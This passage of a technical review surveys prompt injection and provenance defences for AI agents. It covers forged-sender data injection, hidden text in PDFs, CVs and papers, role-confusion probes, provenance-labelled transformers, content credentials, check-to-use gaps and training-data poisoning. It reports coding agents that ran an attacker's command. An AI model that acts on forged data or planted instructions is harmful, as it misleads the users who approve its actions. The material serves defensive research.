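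Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected 100% of attacks in six categories, with no false positives. The evidence is thin, because the paper describes only one representative attack per category and leaves the full evaluation to later appendices. For one category, rephrased versions of a forbidden request, the defence is a language model that scores how far an operation has drifted from the user's original request. The paper calls this layer "advisory" in one table but lists its guarantee as cryptographic in another. Rajagopalan and Rao see policy writing as the biggest limitation, because the system enforces a bad policy as strictly as a good one.

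A valid signature can also be attached to the wrong thing. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Agentic AI Defense*, using instructions hidden in the image data of an email logo. When a tool decodes the image, the software layer between agents and tools attaches a signed label that marks the output as untrusted. But a compromised agent could present a valid label from harmless data when it makes a dangerous call. The layer therefore keeps its own ledger of what has entered each context, and relies on that instead of the label the agent presents. In tests with 24 payloads, the undefended system leaked data every time, a keyword scanner let 62.5% of attacks through, and the full mechanism stopped all of them. The full mechanism also blocked a third of legitimate tasks until the researchers added an audited way to promote data to trusted status.

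### When the tool is right and the model is wrong

All of these methods protect the record that a tool returns, but the model can still misread a correct record. Attack B exploits this weakness. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) contains the most thorough published test of this problem.

They divide an agent's context into the instruction I and the data D, and divide the data into a trusted part D_T and an untrusted part D_U. Trusted data are what the tool or the agent generates by its own logic, such as the sender's address supplied by the mail service, the author of a comment, or the number assigned to a button on a web page. Untrusted data are whatever an outsider can set freely, such as an email's subject and body. "Trusted" therefore means only that the tool reported the data, and a sender's address is only as reliable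 as the email authentication behind it.

The attacker adds some text, D_A, to the untrusted part. In instruction injection, the model then behaves almost as if that text had been part of the instruction:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

In agent data injection, it behaves almost as if the tool had reported the text:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The left-hand sides are identical, so the attacker has the same access in both cases, but the model misses a different boundary in each. Training a model to separate instructions from data addresses only the first equation, because the second concerns a boundary inside the data.

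Tools often return data in JSON, a text format that uses punctuation to separate field names from values and one record from the next. If the body of an email contains text that resembles the end of one record and the start of another, an ordinary program would still find one email, because it reads JSON by strict rules. A language model has no such rules, so it may respond as though there were a second email with its own sender.

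Older software had similar weaknesses, and programmers fixed many of them by escaping, which means marking punctuation inside a value so that a parser doesn't treat it as structure. Escaping doesn't reliably protect a model. Choi and colleagues found that escaped punctuation often misled models, as did imitations that no parser would accept. With GPT-5.2, the variants they tried on JSON succeeded 35.8% to 43.3% of the time.

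In the web version of the attack, a product review can imitate an entry in the numbered list of page elements that a browsing agent receives. The fake entry pairs a real button's number with a false description, so an agent trying to open more reviews clicks "Buy Now" instead.

The researchers also demonstrated the attack on commercial products. When users asked ChatGPT or Claude who had sent a message, the assistants named the forged sender. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) attributed a stranger's comment to the project's maintainer and ran the command it recommended. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

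Choi and colleagues built 157 test cases to measure the weakness in the models themselves. 112 used JSON records, including emails, calendars, shared files and software comments, and 45 used web pages. The questions were simple, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar held. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's data. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Attack success rates on JSON ranged from 31.3% for Gemini 3 Pro to 43.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. Rates on web pages ranged from 33.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini.

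These models are about a year old, and their successors may do better, but resistance to planted instructions is a poor guide to whether they will. In the same study's tests of whole agents, GPT-5.2 without extra defences obeyed planted instructions in 0.2% of attempts but acted on forged data in 49.1%. A drug maker that chose its model by the published rates for instruction injection would have learned almost nothing about how well the model resists attack B.

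### Why approval prompts did not help

Many agents ask a person to confirm risky actions, and the coding agents in the study did so by default. The prompts failed because they gave the user the model's mistaken account of events. Before installing the attacker's software package, Claude Code displayed the command and said the maintainer had suggested it. A user who had asked for the maintainer's fix had good reason to agree. In another attack, a forged tool result led the agent to treat a malicious code change as reviewed and harmless. The prompt identified the change only by its number. Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, asked for permission to click on the site but didn't identify the button.

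The drug maker's equivalent would be a prompt for a clerk to accept the lot "as approved by the quality manager". A better prompt would take its facts directly from the tool's record, not from the model. It could display the sender's address, as the mail server recorded it, above the exact passage the agent is relying on. The clerk would then see the quality manager's name in the passage and the salesperson's address above it. Choi and colleagues did not test such a prompt, and people do click through warnings, but it would at least give the clerk the evidence she needs.

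### Style can outweigh the label

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers one explanation for these errors. The markers between the parts of a chat model's context assign each part a role, such as user, tool output or the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues investigated whether the model's internal state follows the marker or the style of the text.

Researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers for each of five roles, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same in every role, the probe could learn only the trace that the markers leave. The researchers then applied the probe to real conversations in which they had moved user-written text into the markers for tool output. In four open models, it gave this text a 76% to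 88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool output. If the markers governed the model's internal state, the probe should have classed the text as tool output.

The probe's score also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the planted request scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest. Stating in a plain sentence that the request came from the user was enough to raise the score.

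The probes cover models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models may distinguish roles better. The experiments also don't show whether a model can tell a supplier's words from a quality manager's when both arrive under the same role, as tool output. But if writing style can override a genuine role marker, a "From" line in ordinary text is unlikely to work better.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give a mathematical limit on how well anyone could recover the source from inside the model. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates it layer by layer. Suppose an ideal observer sees one vector and must guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

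P_e = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of vectors are. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the best possible observer is wrong 1% of the time.

The two sets of vectors are certain to overlap at the model's input, because the word "approved" becomes the same vector whoever typed it. In later layers, each vector also reflects the surrounding text, so the two sets could in principle separate completely. Pant and colleagues assume that they don't, which makes their result weaker than the paper's talk of impossibility suggests. The result does point to a remedy, though, since a designer can make the vectors differ by source from the start. Pant and colleagues exempt systems that enforce such a separation, or that leave the decision to software outside the model.

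### Random names and stripped punctuation

Choi and colleagues tried two remedies that don't change the model. The first makes the structure of a record unpredictable. The harness adds a random six-character code to every field name, so that "sender" might become "sender_f7x9k2", and tells the model to trust only fields with the right code. On web pages, random codes replace the sequential numbers that identify buttons. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, already used random codes, and the researchers' attack on it failed.

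The second remedy, sanitisation, strips quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from the untrusted text before the model reads it. Each range below runs from the lowest to the highest result among the six models. Utility is the share of questions answered correctly without an attack.

| Defence | Attack success, JSON | Utility, JSON | Attack success, web | Utility, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
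| None | 31.3–43.3% | 81.2–84.8% | 33.3–100% | 97.8–100% |
| Random codes, attacker makes no guess | 0–3.0% | 74.1–83.9% | 0% | 97.8–100% |
| Random codes, attacker guesses correctly | 0–3.0% | 74.1–83.9% | 60.0–100% | 97.8–100% |
| Stripping punctuation | 0–3.0% | 67.9–72.3% | 0–26.7% | 67.2–80.6% |

Random codes look like the better choice. Six characters drawn from lower-case letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion codes, so an outsider will rarely guess one. But a correct guess restored the attack on web pages, and for four of the six models it raised the attack's success rate above the undefended rate. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 33.3% to 73.3%, perhaps because a matching random code made the forged entry more convincing. Leaks are a more realistic danger than guesses, for instance if the harness reuses codes between sessions or the agent repeats one in a reply to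 the supplier.

The JSON results are harder to explain because a correct guess made no real difference there. Secrecy therefore can't be the whole reason the defence worked. The added instruction to trust only certain fields may have made the models follow the structure more carefully. If so, the protection depends partly on the model following an instruction. Spotlighting also depended on this, and it failed once attackers adapted to it. The study tested random codes only against fixed attacks.

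Random codes also need fields or elements to attach to. The purchasing agent's plain-text inbox has none, so the drug maker would first have to make the email tool return structured records. Even then, some attacks work without the code. In the whole-agent tests, the attacks that survived typically added a false item to a list the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment in a total.

Stripping punctuation does more damage because legitimate documents need it too. Web addresses and file paths stop working, and a certificate without its brackets might no longer show which test method or limit belongs to which result. The harness has to remove a wide range of characters because so many can be used to fake structure.

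### Labels that travel outside the text

A more ambitious approach gives the model source labels through a separate channel that no document can write to. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) did this by rotating the vector of every data token by 90 degrees before it reached the model, while leaving the vectors of instruction tokens unchanged. The word "approved" therefore enters the model differently depending on its source, which removes the overlap at the input that Pant and colleagues describe. After ordinary training with no examples of attacks, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one indirect injection benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

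Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, go further with a design they call Provenance-Aware Transformers. The transformer is the standard architecture of language models. The application gives each token a "ring" number: 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and other trusted content, and 3 for untrusted outside content. The model then uses the number in two places. At the input, it adds a learned vector for the ring, called an origin embedding, to the token's usual vector:

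x_i = E_tok(t_i) + α · E_org(r_i)

Here t_i is the token at position i, r_i is its ring, and α is a learned number that controls how strongly the label counts.

The second place is attention, the step in which the model decides how much each position should draw on every other position. It computes a score for each pair, and Zhang and colleagues add a term that depends only on the two rings:

a_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_k + B(r_i, r_j)

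The first part is the standard score, where q_i is the query vector for position i, k_j is the key vector for position j, and d_k is the number of entries in each vector. At the start of the second stage of training, the table B is zero except where the model's own output or trusted content (rings 1 and 2) would draw on untrusted content (ring 3). Those entries start at −δ, a large negative number. Because the model exponentiates the scores, this multiplies the weight of untrusted text by e^(−δ). A δ of 10, for example, would reduce the weight to about 1/22,000 of its original value.

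On Llama 3 8B, planted instructions succeeded between 17.2% and 32.5% of the time across four test sets without a defence, and less than 1% of the time with it. The training examples alone accounted for some of this drop, since the same training without ring labels cut the rates to between 0.3% and 8.6%. The labels mattered most when the attacks differed from those in training. On one such set, the success rate against Mistral 7B was 17.77% with training alone and 0.03% with labels.

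The defence also remained fairly effective against attackers with full access to the model's weights. The success rate of one optimised attack fell from 50.71% to 1.44%. Another's fell from about 48% to 1.56% according to the paper's table, or 0.87% according to its text. When the researchers set the attention term to zero in the finished model, attack success rose to between 8% and 98%, so suppressing attention provides most of the protection.

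However, these results are much less relevant to the purchasing agent because of how Zhang and colleagues labelled their data. To build an attack example, they labelled a harmless document ring 2, inserted a malicious instruction, and labelled only the inserted words ring 3. The model therefore received a trusted document with the attacker's instruction already marked. They describe this procedure for their training data and the matching test set, and their account of a later experiment suggests that the other tests used similar labels. With labels this accurate, the harness could delete everything in ring 3 and would need no new architecture.

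A real harness can record that a certificate came from the supplier, but it can't identify which sentence in it is malicious. It would have to put the whole certificate in ring 3, and the model would then largely ignore the assay result along with any hidden command. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design suppresses legitimate ring 3 content just as unconditionally as an attack. Their test of general usefulness doesn't measure this loss, because it consists of ordinary user requests with no outside documents.

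Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, use more realistic labels. They usually mark everything a tool returns as untrusted, though the model still has to use it. A transformer computes attention in many parallel units called heads, which tend to specialise. Shilov and colleagues give each head its own learned gates, which scale its attention to untrusted text by a factor between 0 and 1. A head involved in following instructions can then attend very little to untrusted text, while other heads still extract facts from it.

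They tested the gates against an attacker model trained to write successful injections. On GPT-OSS-20B, the strongest attacker succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 85% against SecAlign, a leading defence based on training, and 10% against the gates. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%. In most tests on simulated agent tasks, the gates reduced utility little or not at all, whereas a version of ASIDE completed only 10% of AgentDojo tasks because it struggled to use tools. An attacker with access to the model's weights could still reach a 50% success rate against the gates, but needed about three times as much computing power as against the undefended model.

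Those attacks used planted instructions. The usual labels would do little against a forged sender, because they mark the email tool's whole result as untrusted, so the real "From" line and an imitation in the body carry the same label. The harness could label them separately, since it has the mail server's record before it builds the context. The imitation would then carry the body's label however much it looked like a header. It is an open question whether a model would treat the two differently, and the public test cases from Choi and colleagues would be a good way to find out.

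Finer labels still wouldn't identify individuals. Four rings can distinguish the supplier from the drug maker, but not a warehouse worker from the quality manager, because both of their comments in the ticket would be labelled internal. To tell those two apart, the model would need a label for each account, or the harness would have to check the approval itself.

The harness also has to assign the right label. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (2025) describes a system that seals every token with a keyed hash of its content, its trust level and its position. If anything changes the label later, verification fails and the request stops. But if the harness marks a forwarded supplier email as trusted because the buyer sent it, the wrong label will still pass verification.

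## Originality: the source document and the copy the model receives

Several programs convert the supplier's certificate to text, split the text into pieces and select some of them. The purchasing agent's model receives only those pieces. Drug regulators have rules about when a copy may replace an original, and most of what the model receives would not meet them.

### Originals, true copies and summaries

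An original record, the first capture of some information, can be static or dynamic. The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) describes a static record as a fixed one, such as a sheet of paper or an image, and a dynamic record as one that the reader can interact with. (CGMP stands for current good manufacturing practice.)

The assay on a certificate often comes from chromatography, which separates the substances in a sample and plots each one as a peak. In the dynamic file, a reviewer can move the baseline from which the software measures the peaks and see how the result changes. A printout fixes one baseline. The FDA also warns that a printout of an infrared spectrum may leave out contaminants if it doesn't cover the full range.

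A true copy is a verified copy that keeps the original's information and metadata. For electronic records, the FDA also expects the copy to preserve the original's static or dynamic nature, and the MHRA allows a different file format if the record's full meaning and history are preserved. For a paper record, PIC/S expects the sender to photocopy the original, check that nothing is missing, and sign and date the copy. It also expects the recipient to be able to check that signature. A document that falls short of a true copy is a summary report, which PIC/S tells companies not to rely on alone.

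By these definitions, the supplier's certificate is already a summary. The original is the laboratory's chromatography file, which the drug maker may never see. The agent's pipeline can at best preserve the certificate's PDF as it arrived.

### From the PDF to the context

A PDF is largely a set of drawing instructions, which place characters at given coordinates in a given font, size and colour. It need not contain anything that marks a table as a table. Between the arrival of the file and the model's answer, the certificate may go through most of these steps:

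| Step | Lost | Possibly added | True copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the attachment | The email around it, including the sender | Nothing | Yes, after a check that the files are identical |
| Text extraction | Colour, size, position, table layout, signatures | Text that no reader of the page can see | No |
| Character recognition (instead of extraction) | Hidden text, signatures, links | Misread characters | No |
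| Splitting into passages | Headings, units and footnotes that land in another passage | Repeated text where passages overlap | No |
| Indexing | Exact wording | Nothing | No, only a finding aid |
| Retrieval | Every passage not selected | Passages from other documents | No |
| Summary | Whatever the model leaves out | The model's wording and mistakes | No, at best a summary report |

Text extraction does the most damage. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, point out that it can discard coordinates, rendering modes, annotations and fonts, which may be the only evidence that a piece of text is suspicious. The white type in attack A is an example. Extraction can also garble honest documents. Suppose the certificate's table has the limits in one column and the results in the next. A tool that reads down the columns will output all the limits and then all the results, and the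 model has to infer which limit goes with which result.

Character recognition works from a picture of the page. It drops the hidden command, because white type on white paper is invisible in the picture, but it might misread 91.0 as 97.0 and make a failing lot appear to pass. Regulators want a second check on critical figures entered by hand, and that seems reasonable here too.

The harness then cuts long documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. If the lot number is at the top of page 1 and the assay is on page 3, the passage with the assay may not include the lot number. An indexing program converts each passage into a vector that roughly represents its topic, and retrieval picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the request's vector. A search for the assay might return the result without the footnote about a repeated test, or return the assay of a different lot.

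Some agents also have a model summarise long documents first. A summary of attack A's certificate might state that the lot requires acceptance before any other step. By then the command has lost its white type and its position on the page, and the company's own software has reworded it.

The drug maker can't avoid these working copies, but it doesn't have to base a decision on them. The harness can keep the PDF unchanged and store each passage with the file's hash, the page number and the coordinates. Before the agent accepts a lot, ordinary code can read the lot number and assay from their places in the PDF's table and compare them with the figures the agent used. This would catch errors the pipeline introduced, but not a certificate that was malicious from the start.

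### What a hash check catches

RAND's *Data Provenance* recommends hashing and digital signatures, among other ways to validate a digital document. A hash check shows whether a file has changed since someone computed the first hash, so its usefulness depends on when they computed it.

Suppose the harness hashes the certificate on arrival, and a week later someone with access to the shared folder changes the assay from 91.0 to 99.2. The file no longer matches its hash, so the harness can refuse it. In attack C the certificate contains the same false figure, but the supplier typed it before sending the file. The first hash already covers 99.2, so every later check will pass. The hidden command in attack A was also in the file on arrival, so the check shows only that the file hasn't changed since then. If the supplier's laboratory computed the hash and sent it separately, the drug maker could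 detect a command that the salesperson added on the way, but not one that the laboratory added.

Regulators can treat the first capture as a sound starting point because identified staff make it under supervision. An attacker's original should not be trusted in this way, and a faithful copy of it will include the attack. The character-recognition copy is not a true copy, but it is safer for the model to read if the document contains attack A. The company should therefore archive the exact file, but it need not give the model all of the file's text.

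Hashes also have two practical problems. Opening a PDF and saving it again often changes the file without changing the visible page, which causes false alarms. The PDF's hash also doesn't cover the text the harness extracted from it. Someone could alter a passage in the index without changing the PDF's hash, so the stored passages need their own hashes.

### One file, two readings

Requiring a record to be legible assumes that every reader reads the same text. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) catalogues many ways a PDF or web page can break this assumption. The text can match its background, be tiny or transparent, sit beyond the edge of the page or under an image, or belong to a layer that the file switches off. Murray found that pdftotext, a common extraction tool, ignores switched-off layers, but ChatGPT could read them. A check for hidden text therefore has to examine the text that the agent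 receives.

A font determines which shape appears for each character code, so a malicious font can not only hide text but also make a file display different text from what software extracts. A certificate could show the quality manager an assay of 91.0 while the agent receives 99.2, and the supplier could later point out that the page displayed the true figure.

#### Research papers

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, July 2025) identified 18 arXiv papers with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, mostly in white or microscopic type. Ten only demanded a positive review. Three contained a full outline for the review, including trivial weaknesses for the model to mention. Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules, but Lin replies that a trap doesn't need to ask for praise. The count is a minimum, since authors could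 have hidden text in the version they submitted for review and removed it before posting the paper on arXiv.

These particular prompts may have had little effect. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of one of them, in which the model did not follow the request to leave out negatives and would have given a very high rating anyway. Lin found no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

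Conference organisers have provided better evidence that hidden text can work by using it themselves. The organisers of ICML, a large machine learning conference, put hidden prompts into every paper submitted in 2026 and identified hundreds of reviewers who were using AI against the rules, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers broke rules they had agreed to. This use of hidden text also complicates detection, because a filter that treated all hidden text as an attack would have rejected every paper at the conference.

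#### CVs

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement, covering 196,682 CVs held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and dating back to 2019. The main detector first looks for tiny type, colours close to the background and text that leaves almost no visible mark on the rendered page. A language model then judges whether each suspicious excerpt is an attempt at manipulation or a harmless leftover of the design. The detector flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%.

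More than 90% of those CVs contained no command, only hidden lists of skills, descriptions of experience, or requirements copied from the job advertisement. This is closer to attack C, except that the applicants concealed the content. The researchers call it "data injection", but it doesn't involve the forged metadata of attack B. Some applicants were already doing it in 2019, presumably to fool keyword searches. In the dataset that goes back that far, the rate was 0.6% to 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in late 2025.

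Zhang and colleagues' claim that their 1% is a conservative lower bound is doubtful. Their manual checks suggest that about 86% of the detector's 2,030 alerts were correct, or roughly 1,750. They also found no hidden text in 100 CVs that two detectors had passed, but a sample that small can't rule out hidden text in 3% of passed CVs, which would mean more missed cases than detected ones. The true rate could be slightly below 1% or several times higher.

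The study didn't test whether the hidden text helped anyone. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulation with 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job postings. A model rated each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack succeeded if it raised the rating. The attacks included commands, invisible keywords and invented experience, and some types succeeded more than 80% of the time. Adding defensive instructions to the prompt reduced attack success by only 10.1% and increased false rejections by 12.5%.

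### Comparing the page with the text

A filter that receives only extracted text can't distinguish a hidden list of skills from a visible one. Zhang and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a classifier designed to detect injected commands, on 10,000 CVs, and it caught 5% of those with hidden text. Thienpreecha and Subramanian hid commands in thousands of computer-generated PDFs. PromptGuard did better on these, but still caught only 25% of those in the test set.

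The alternative is to render the page as a person would see it and compare it with the extracted text. Murray's tool, PhantomLint, searches each block of text for wording that resembles known attack phrases. When it finds a match, it renders that part of the page, runs character recognition on the image, and reports any suspicious words that are missing from the image. It found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that contained one and raised no alarm on six documents whose prompts were visible. On 3,257 papers accepted at ICML in 2025, it raised three alarms, all false.

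That record is less impressive than it looks, because Murray collected most of the real documents by searching for phrases like those on the tool's list. The default list has ten entries, none of which resembles an assay result. The tool also ignores numbers when it identifies hidden words, so it would miss the font that turns 91.0 into 99.2. The drug maker would need to compare everything on the page, including the numbers.

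Zhang and colleagues tested a fuller comparison by giving a model that can read images both the rendered pages and the extracted text, and asking it what was missing from the pages. About 93% of the model's alerts were correct. Each CV took 25 seconds and cost 1.3 cents, compared with 1.4 seconds and 0.01 cents for the main detector. The model sometimes reported visible text as hidden, and it timed out on some documents, mostly very long ones. These faults are tolerable for a company that receives a few dozen short certificates a day and can send doubtful ones to a clerk.

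Detectors can also learn from the PDF's structure and text together. Thienpreecha and Subramanian trained one that caught 971 of 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones. But one program had generated all the injected files, and the result didn't carry over to every new kind of attack. When they excluded acrostics (messages spelled out by, for example, the first letters of lines) from the training data, the detector scored the injected file above its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

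Comparison also can't detect a command that is visible but easy to overlook, such as a sentence in the small print at the foot of the certificate. Some designs therefore combine filters with a warning to the model. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) found that 16.7% of attacks on a synthetic set of CVs still worked against filters alone. Adding a fence around the candidate's text and telling the model to treat it as inert reduced this to zero, but the attacker in that test adapted only by rephrasing. Spotlighting relies on much the same idea, and it failed against attackers who searched harder for an attack that worked.

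A simpler control is to give the model only the rendered page, so that hidden text doesn't reach it. The drug maker would have to accept some misread characters and check the critical figures separately. It would also have to allow for software that can read text people can't see. Murray's character-recognition program could read type one shade away from pure white, so he blurred low-contrast areas before running it. Web pages take longer because scripts may keep changing what is on the screen. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) loaded each page in a browser and waited 30 seconds before judging whether text was visible.

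Rendering would stop attack A but not attacks B or C. The forged approval in attack B is visible in the body of the email, and the 99.2% in attack C is visible to anyone who opens the certificate.

### Signed edit histories

Content Credentials attach a record of a document's history to the document. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It is mainly used for photographs and video, but the specification also covers PDFs.

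Software that supports the standard adds a signed manifest to the file. The manifest records which program created the file, what edits followed, and a hash of the content. When another supporting program edits the file, it adds a new manifest that refers to the previous one, so a reader can trace the recorded edits back.

Suppose the supplier's laboratory issues its certificate with credentials, and the salesperson then adds the hidden command. If he uses an editor that supports credentials, the history includes an edit made after the laboratory finished. If he uses any other editor, the content no longer matches the signed hash. In both cases, the harness has a reason to stop that a hash computed on arrival would not have provided.

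An attacker could delete the manifest and send an ordinary PDF with no recorded history. Manifests are also lost without any attack, since many websites and conversion tools strip metadata, and printing and scanning a page always removes it. Text extraction drops the manifest as well, so the harness has to check the file's credentials before extracting the text. The standard allows for watermarks and fingerprints that help software find a lost manifest, but only if somebody has stored a copy where the software can look it up.

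A missing manifest therefore proves little while most genuine documents lack one. The drug maker's older certificates have none, and neither do those from suppliers whose laboratory software doesn't support the standard. The company could require credentials from its regular suppliers and have the agent reject certificates without them. An employee could compare each older file with the supplier's archived copy and sign a dated statement confirming the check. That would protect the file from then on, but its earlier history would still be missing.

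The credentials are also only as reliable as the software that signs them. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates behind its cameras' credentials after a user showed that one model would sign an image it hadn't captured. A laboratory system that lets someone type in 99.2% would likewise sign the certificate in attack C, with a complete and correct edit history.

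## Contemporaneity: when a record was made, checked and still valid

A faithful copy of a genuine document can still be wrong to act on, because a newer version has replaced it or someone changed it after the last check. Regulators' requirements on time mainly concern the moment of recording. They want entries made promptly and any electronic timestamp taken from a clock that the person making the entry can't alter. PIC/S expects companies to block ordinary users' access to system clocks and to synchronise connected systems, and the WHO guideline also restricts who can change time zones. The order of events can matter as much as the time. In a PIC/S example, four raw materials go into a mixing vessel. If their order affects the product, a system that gives all four additions the same timestamp may not comply.

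An agent needs more than the time a record was made, because it may read a document months after someone wrote it and act on it even later.

### Five times in the life of a document

| Time | What happens | What the agent usually knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Written | The author finishes the content | A date the author typed |
| Fetched | The harness copies the content from a mailbox, folder or website | The harness's own clock time, if it keeps one |
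| Checked | A person or program decides that the content is acceptable | Often nothing |
| Used | The agent acts on the content | The time of the tool call |
| Superseded | Someone replaces or withdraws the content | Nothing, unless a register links the old version to the new one |

The drug maker can use its own clock to record when a document is fetched and used, and when it runs any check itself, but it has to rely on the author for the time of writing. Even an email's date line comes from the sender's software, although the receiving server adds its own time of arrival. In attack B, the salesperson types the date of the quality manager's supposed approval along with everything else.

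To act safely, the agent must use exactly the content that was checked, and use it before anyone supersedes it. Mistakes and attackers can break either condition.

### A genuine specification that no longer applies

Suppose version 3 of the drug maker's specification for the ingredient set a minimum assay of 90%, and version 4 raised it to 95% on 1 September. Both files are still in the document store. Their wording is nearly the same, so their vectors are almost identical and a search may return either one. The version number might be on the cover page, in a different passage from the minimum. In October the agent retrieves the minimum from version 3, compares it with the true assay of 91.0%, and accepts the lot.

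This example involves no attack. The right department wrote version 3, its signature is valid, and its hash matches. But an attacker could exploit the same weakness without forging anything. For instance, the salesperson could attach a signed copy of version 3 to his email "for convenience".

Manufacturers have long had this problem with paper documents. PIC/S expects every controlled document to have a version number, and an index to list details such as its effective date and next review date. Staff should have access only to the current approved version. The company should archive old versions and restrict access to them rather than delete them, because an investigator looking into a batch from July needs the limit that applied in July. A procedure printed for reference should show the time of printing and a short period of validity.

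The equivalent for an agent is a register, outside the model, that returns the version of a specification in force on a given date. The harness would query this register for the current specification instead of searching for text that resembles one.

### Changes between the check and the use

Programmers call this gap "time of check to time of use". Suppose the agent reads a certificate in the shared folder at 10:00 and finds it in order, and the acceptance tool opens the same file at 10:04 to copy the results into the stock system. Anyone who can edit the folder has four minutes to swap the file.

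*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of language-model agents acting on material that has changed since it was checked. Using 66 realistic tasks, it tested rewriting the prompt, monitoring the checked material for changes, and fusing tools to shorten the gap between check and use. Together, these reduced the share of runs with the vulnerability from 12% to 8%, a fairly small gain. Web pages are a harder case because they change constantly. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work that found the problem in ten open-source browser agents, where a page can change after the agent plans a click but before it clicks.

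If the certificate is a file, the harness can ensure that the file accepted is the one the agent checked. It hashes the certificate when the agent checks it and passes the hash to the acceptance tool, which rejects any file that doesn't match.

The gap can also last for years in training data. The maintainers of large image datasets often publish only each image's web address and caption, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps long after the maintainers saw them. In the meantime some domains expire, and whoever buys one can put a different image at the old address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) called this split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, because the maintainer and the downloader see different content at the same address.

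For each of the ten datasets the researchers studied, $60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of the images. To find out whether anyone still downloaded these old datasets, they bought some of the expired domains, served no images, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also trained a model on a private copy of one dataset in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. This made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

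A hash stops split-view poisoning if the downloader checks it. The maintainer publishes a hash of each image as first seen, and the downloader discards any image that doesn't match, so the content used is the content that someone checked. Six of the datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues reported the problem. Two older datasets already had hashes, but for each dataset only one of the six most popular download scripts verified them.

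Hash checks also reject legitimate changes. Of the images in a dataset first downloaded in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but 1.8 million of these no longer matched their hashes, many probably because they had just been resized or recompressed. The drug maker would have the same problem with a supplier's page of delivery dates, which should change over time. Strict hashes work well for documents that should stay the same, such as specifications and signed certificates.

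### Material that arrives before the review

Wikipedia publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, and many developers train models on them. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot program copies the article before they do, the bad edit stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues called timing an edit to exploit this "front-running poisoning".

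The timing is easy to predict because the program works through the articles in order and at a steady pace:

t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

Here t_i is when the program will copy article i, and t_0 is when the current snapshot starts. The terms marked "prev" are the same two times for the previous snapshot. If the program reached an article five hours into the previous snapshot, it will probably reach it about five hours into the current one. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the true time.

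They then used records of past edits to estimate that a well-timed change would survive until the copy in 6.5% of English articles. Across 35 other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

A hash doesn't help here, because it would be computed from a snapshot that already contains the bad edit. The article was copied before moderators had reviewed the edit, so the remedy is to let them finish first. Wikipedia could hold each copied article for a day and apply any corrections from trusted moderators before releasing the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extending the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikipedia could also copy articles in random order, so that an attacker would have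 to keep the edit in place for the whole copying period. If moderators take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the copying is spread over 24 hours, this protects 1 − 2.5/24 of the articles, or about 90%.

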